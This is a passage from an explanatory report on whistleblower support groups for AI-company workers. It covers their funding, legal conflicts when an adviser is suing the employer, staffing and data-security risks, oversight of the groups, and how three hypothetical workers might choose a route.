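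Other intermediaries rely on large foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* records a grant of $600,000 over three years from 2026. The Hewlett Foundation gave Whistleblower Aid $100,000 in 2024. Before LASST existed, its founder received $125,000 to explore setting up a legal research group on biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy's *Tyler Whitmer scoping work for biosecurity legal research*.

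| Organisation | Some of its known funding | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Psst | $416,000 at the start, nearly all from one grant | Works with journalists, supports the Grassley bill and plans to file briefs in court cases |
| AIWI | $251,000 recommended in Tallinn's 2025 round | Campaigns for published company policies and stronger laws |
| LASST | $150,000 recommended in the same round | Sues AI companies, writes court briefs and campaigns |
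| The Signals Network | $600,000 over three years from the MacArthur Foundation | Trains journalists and supports the Grassley bill |
| Whistleblower Aid | $100,000 from the Hewlett Foundation | Arranges congressional hearings and press coverage |

Much of this campaigning could help Nora, who would benefit from a published policy and a stronger law. But it can also draw an intermediary into a dispute before the facts are clear. Koch, Scorah and Alex Turner published their article less than two weeks after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. They argued that the case showed the dangers of letting AI companies police themselves. An OpenAI employee who believed the company's account might hesitate to ask AIWI or Psst for neutral advice.

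### When an adviser is suing the employer

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* includes the sentence "Defendants must be stopped" and names Tyler Whitmer of LASST among the nonprofits' lawyers.

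LASST is also one of the organisations that AIWI recommends to workers who want free, confidential legal advice. Its whistleblower fund, if it is still open, can pay for "affirmative impact litigation", lawsuits intended to change how companies or governments behave. LASST is open about this side of its work. It helped organise a coalition against OpenAI's plan to restructure, and says its research revealed that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to consider the public interest).

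Suppose Nora works for one of the five companies. She wants it to correct the safety report, and she wants to keep her job. The nonprofits suing her employer might want her test result before an important hearing, as evidence that the company knew its chatbot was dangerous, while she would rather wait until she had found another job. If the company offered to correct the report and pay her in return for her silence about the dispute, she might want to accept, but the nonprofits would lose a witness.

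The Model Rules put several limits on a lawyer in this position:

- The client decides what she wants to achieve and whether to settle.
- The lawyer cannot generally reveal her information, or use it against her interests, without her informed consent.
- If there is a significant risk that duties to another client or the lawyer's own interests would limit the help she gets, the lawyer needs each affected client's informed consent in writing. Some conflicts are too serious for consent to cure.
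- Somebody else who pays the lawyer's fees cannot interfere with the lawyer's judgement.

These rules would stop LASST's fund from telling Nora's lawyer to reject a settlement. But the fund could decline to pay for the next stage of her case, so she might feel pressure to follow its preferences.

Another rule could prevent LASST's lawyers from advising Nora at all. Lawyers who are suing a company generally cannot discuss the case with certain employees unless the company's lawyers agree. In California, the rule covers employees whose own actions could make the company liable, even if the employee contacts the lawyers first. If Nora's tests were relevant to the lawsuit, LASST might have to send her to another lawyer before hearing the details. The rule does not usually cover former employees.

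There is no sign that LASST has used anything a whistleblower told it in confidence in the lawsuit. The complaint opens with news reports, executives' public statements and one of Anthropic's stock market filings. LASST's lawyers may also know more than most about the technical and legal questions Nora faces. But her employer could use the lawsuit to portray her as part of a campaign to shut the company down, so she would have good reason to ask about the lawsuit in her first call.

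### Small staffs and many secrets

Psst's *About Us* lists two staff lawyers, including Jennifer Gibson, who also runs the organisation. Psst has advertised for a legal fellow to spend a year answering first requests for help and working on the Safe. The post is unpaid, so the fellow must find funding from a university, law firm or similar source. Psst requires fellows to keep what they learn confidential, but Nora might still want to know who would read her request and who was paying them. AIWI lists ten people, three of them volunteers.

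A small staff does not necessarily mean a worse service. In its first year, Psst received about 50 requests for each of its two current lawyers. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC receives between 500 and 830 tips a year for each person who sifts them. But if one of Psst's lawyers fell ill, the other would have to do the work of both.

Small organisations also have to limit the cases they take. Psst works only in English and concentrates on technology and government. It does not accept classified information, large dumps of documents or most individual employment disputes. These limits protect its staff's time, but a worker it turns away has waited several days and told one more organisation about the problem.

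Collecting many workers' reports in one place creates another risk. Suppose 200 workers each keep a report on their own phone, and each phone independently has a 2% chance of being broken into each year. On average, intruders read four reports a year. If all 200 workers put their reports in one system with the same 2% risk, the average is still four, but a single break-in would expose all 200. A system holding 200 reports is a more attractive target than one person's phone, so its risk may be higher than 2%.

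Psst has advertised a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe with secure hardware. It is also looking for volunteers to test the Safe's security. Volunteers may find serious flaws, but a worker can't judge how thorough they were unless Psst publishes what they checked.

### Who checks the intermediaries?

Neither Psst nor AIWI appears to publish a complaints procedure or an outside audit of how its staff handle reports. Experts audit the GlobaLeaks software that AIWI uses, but those audits would not reveal whether an employee had gossiped about a case.

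Workers can also complain about a lawyer to the state body that licenses lawyers. AIWI's host organisation is in Germany, where a data protection authority can investigate the misuse of personal information. US charities publish tax returns showing their income and spending, although they can usually withhold donors' names. But an anonymous worker may have to reveal who she is, and perhaps what she reported, to show that somebody mishandled her case.

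Psst's board can question its managers. It includes a fraud expert, the whistleblowers Mark MacGann and Ed Pierson, and Mary Inman, a partner at a law firm that represents whistleblowers. They know the field well, but they also believe in Psst's work. An outside reviewer who could read a few closed cases, with the workers' permission, would be more independent.

### What the employer may lose

If Nora puts her report in the Safe, her company may not hear about the problem for months, even though it might have been able to fix the chatbot in a day, for example by ending long conversations about medicines and telling people to ask a pharmacist. If the company first learns of it from a reporter with a deadline, executives may turn to lawyers and press officers before they ask an engineer to rerun the test.

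Companies also have to keep control of sensitive information, which was the reason OpenAI gave for the October dismissals. An employer may still consider a disclosure to a safety organisation a leak, because the company can't control who sees the information next.

Intermediaries can reply that asking for advice does not stop a worker from raising the problem internally. In AIWI's fictional example, Tom used his expert's answers to persuade his own team. The company's complaint is also weaker if the right people there already know about the problem than if only the worker does. If a manager removed Nora's test on purpose, the company had its early chance to fix the chatbot and did not take it.

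### Comparing three workers

How much each drawback matters depends on the worker. Nora's situation differs from those of Wanjiru, who grades chatbot answers for an outsourcing company in Nairobi, and Marek, a security engineer at an AI company. Marek has found that anyone can read strangers' conversations with a chatbot by changing a number in a web address.

| Worker | Most important need | Route that seems to fit best | Main cost |
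|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | To find out what her evidence means | A lawyer who can consult an expert | Several days, during which people keep using the chatbot |
| Wanjiru | To find out who is responsible and get local help | An international support group and a lawyer in Kenya | A slow process that involves more people |
| Marek | To get the flaw fixed before somebody exploits it | The company's security team, with legal advice at the same time | His anonymity inside the company |

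Nora knows only part of what happened. A lawyer could let her discuss the actual test with an expert, whereas Third Opinion would take longer and could answer only a disguised question. The Safe might find a colleague who knows why the company left the test out, but it might also fail to connect them, and people are already using the chatbot. If the expert thought the result was probably a fluke, Nora might decide to do nothing more. If not, she could ask her company whether anyone had rerun the test. She might get an answer that afternoon, but her managers would then know she was interested in the test.

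Wanjiru has seen dozens of dangerous answers but does not know which company made the chatbot, so she could not reliably tag a report in the Safe. If she used the outsourcing company's name, her report would not match Nora's. US whistleblower laws might not protect her. The Signals Network could help her look for a Kenyan lawyer, and a data workers' association might know which developer her employer works for. If that developer accepted reports from contractors, its internal channel might then be the quickest way to get the chatbot fixed. But the outsourcing company could lose the contract because of her report, so she would have to consider the risk to her job and her colleagues'.

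Marek understands the flaw and knows who can fix it, so he has little to gain from a match or a second opinion. If an attacker has a 3% chance of finding the flaw each day, the chance of discovery is about 14% within five days and 60% within 30. The company's security team might fix it in a few hours. Going public first would tell attackers where to look, and Hush Line warns that US workers who go to journalists first can lose some legal protection.

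Marek would have a stronger reason to report the flaw outside the company if his managers ignored him, as Attaullah Baig says WhatsApp's executives ignored his warnings. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible and can withhold the finder's name. It normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, which gives the company a reason to act. Marek's confidentiality agreement might forbid him from sending the center the details, so he would want to ask a lawyer about that on the day he reported the flaw internally, before he knew whether he would need to report it elsewhere.
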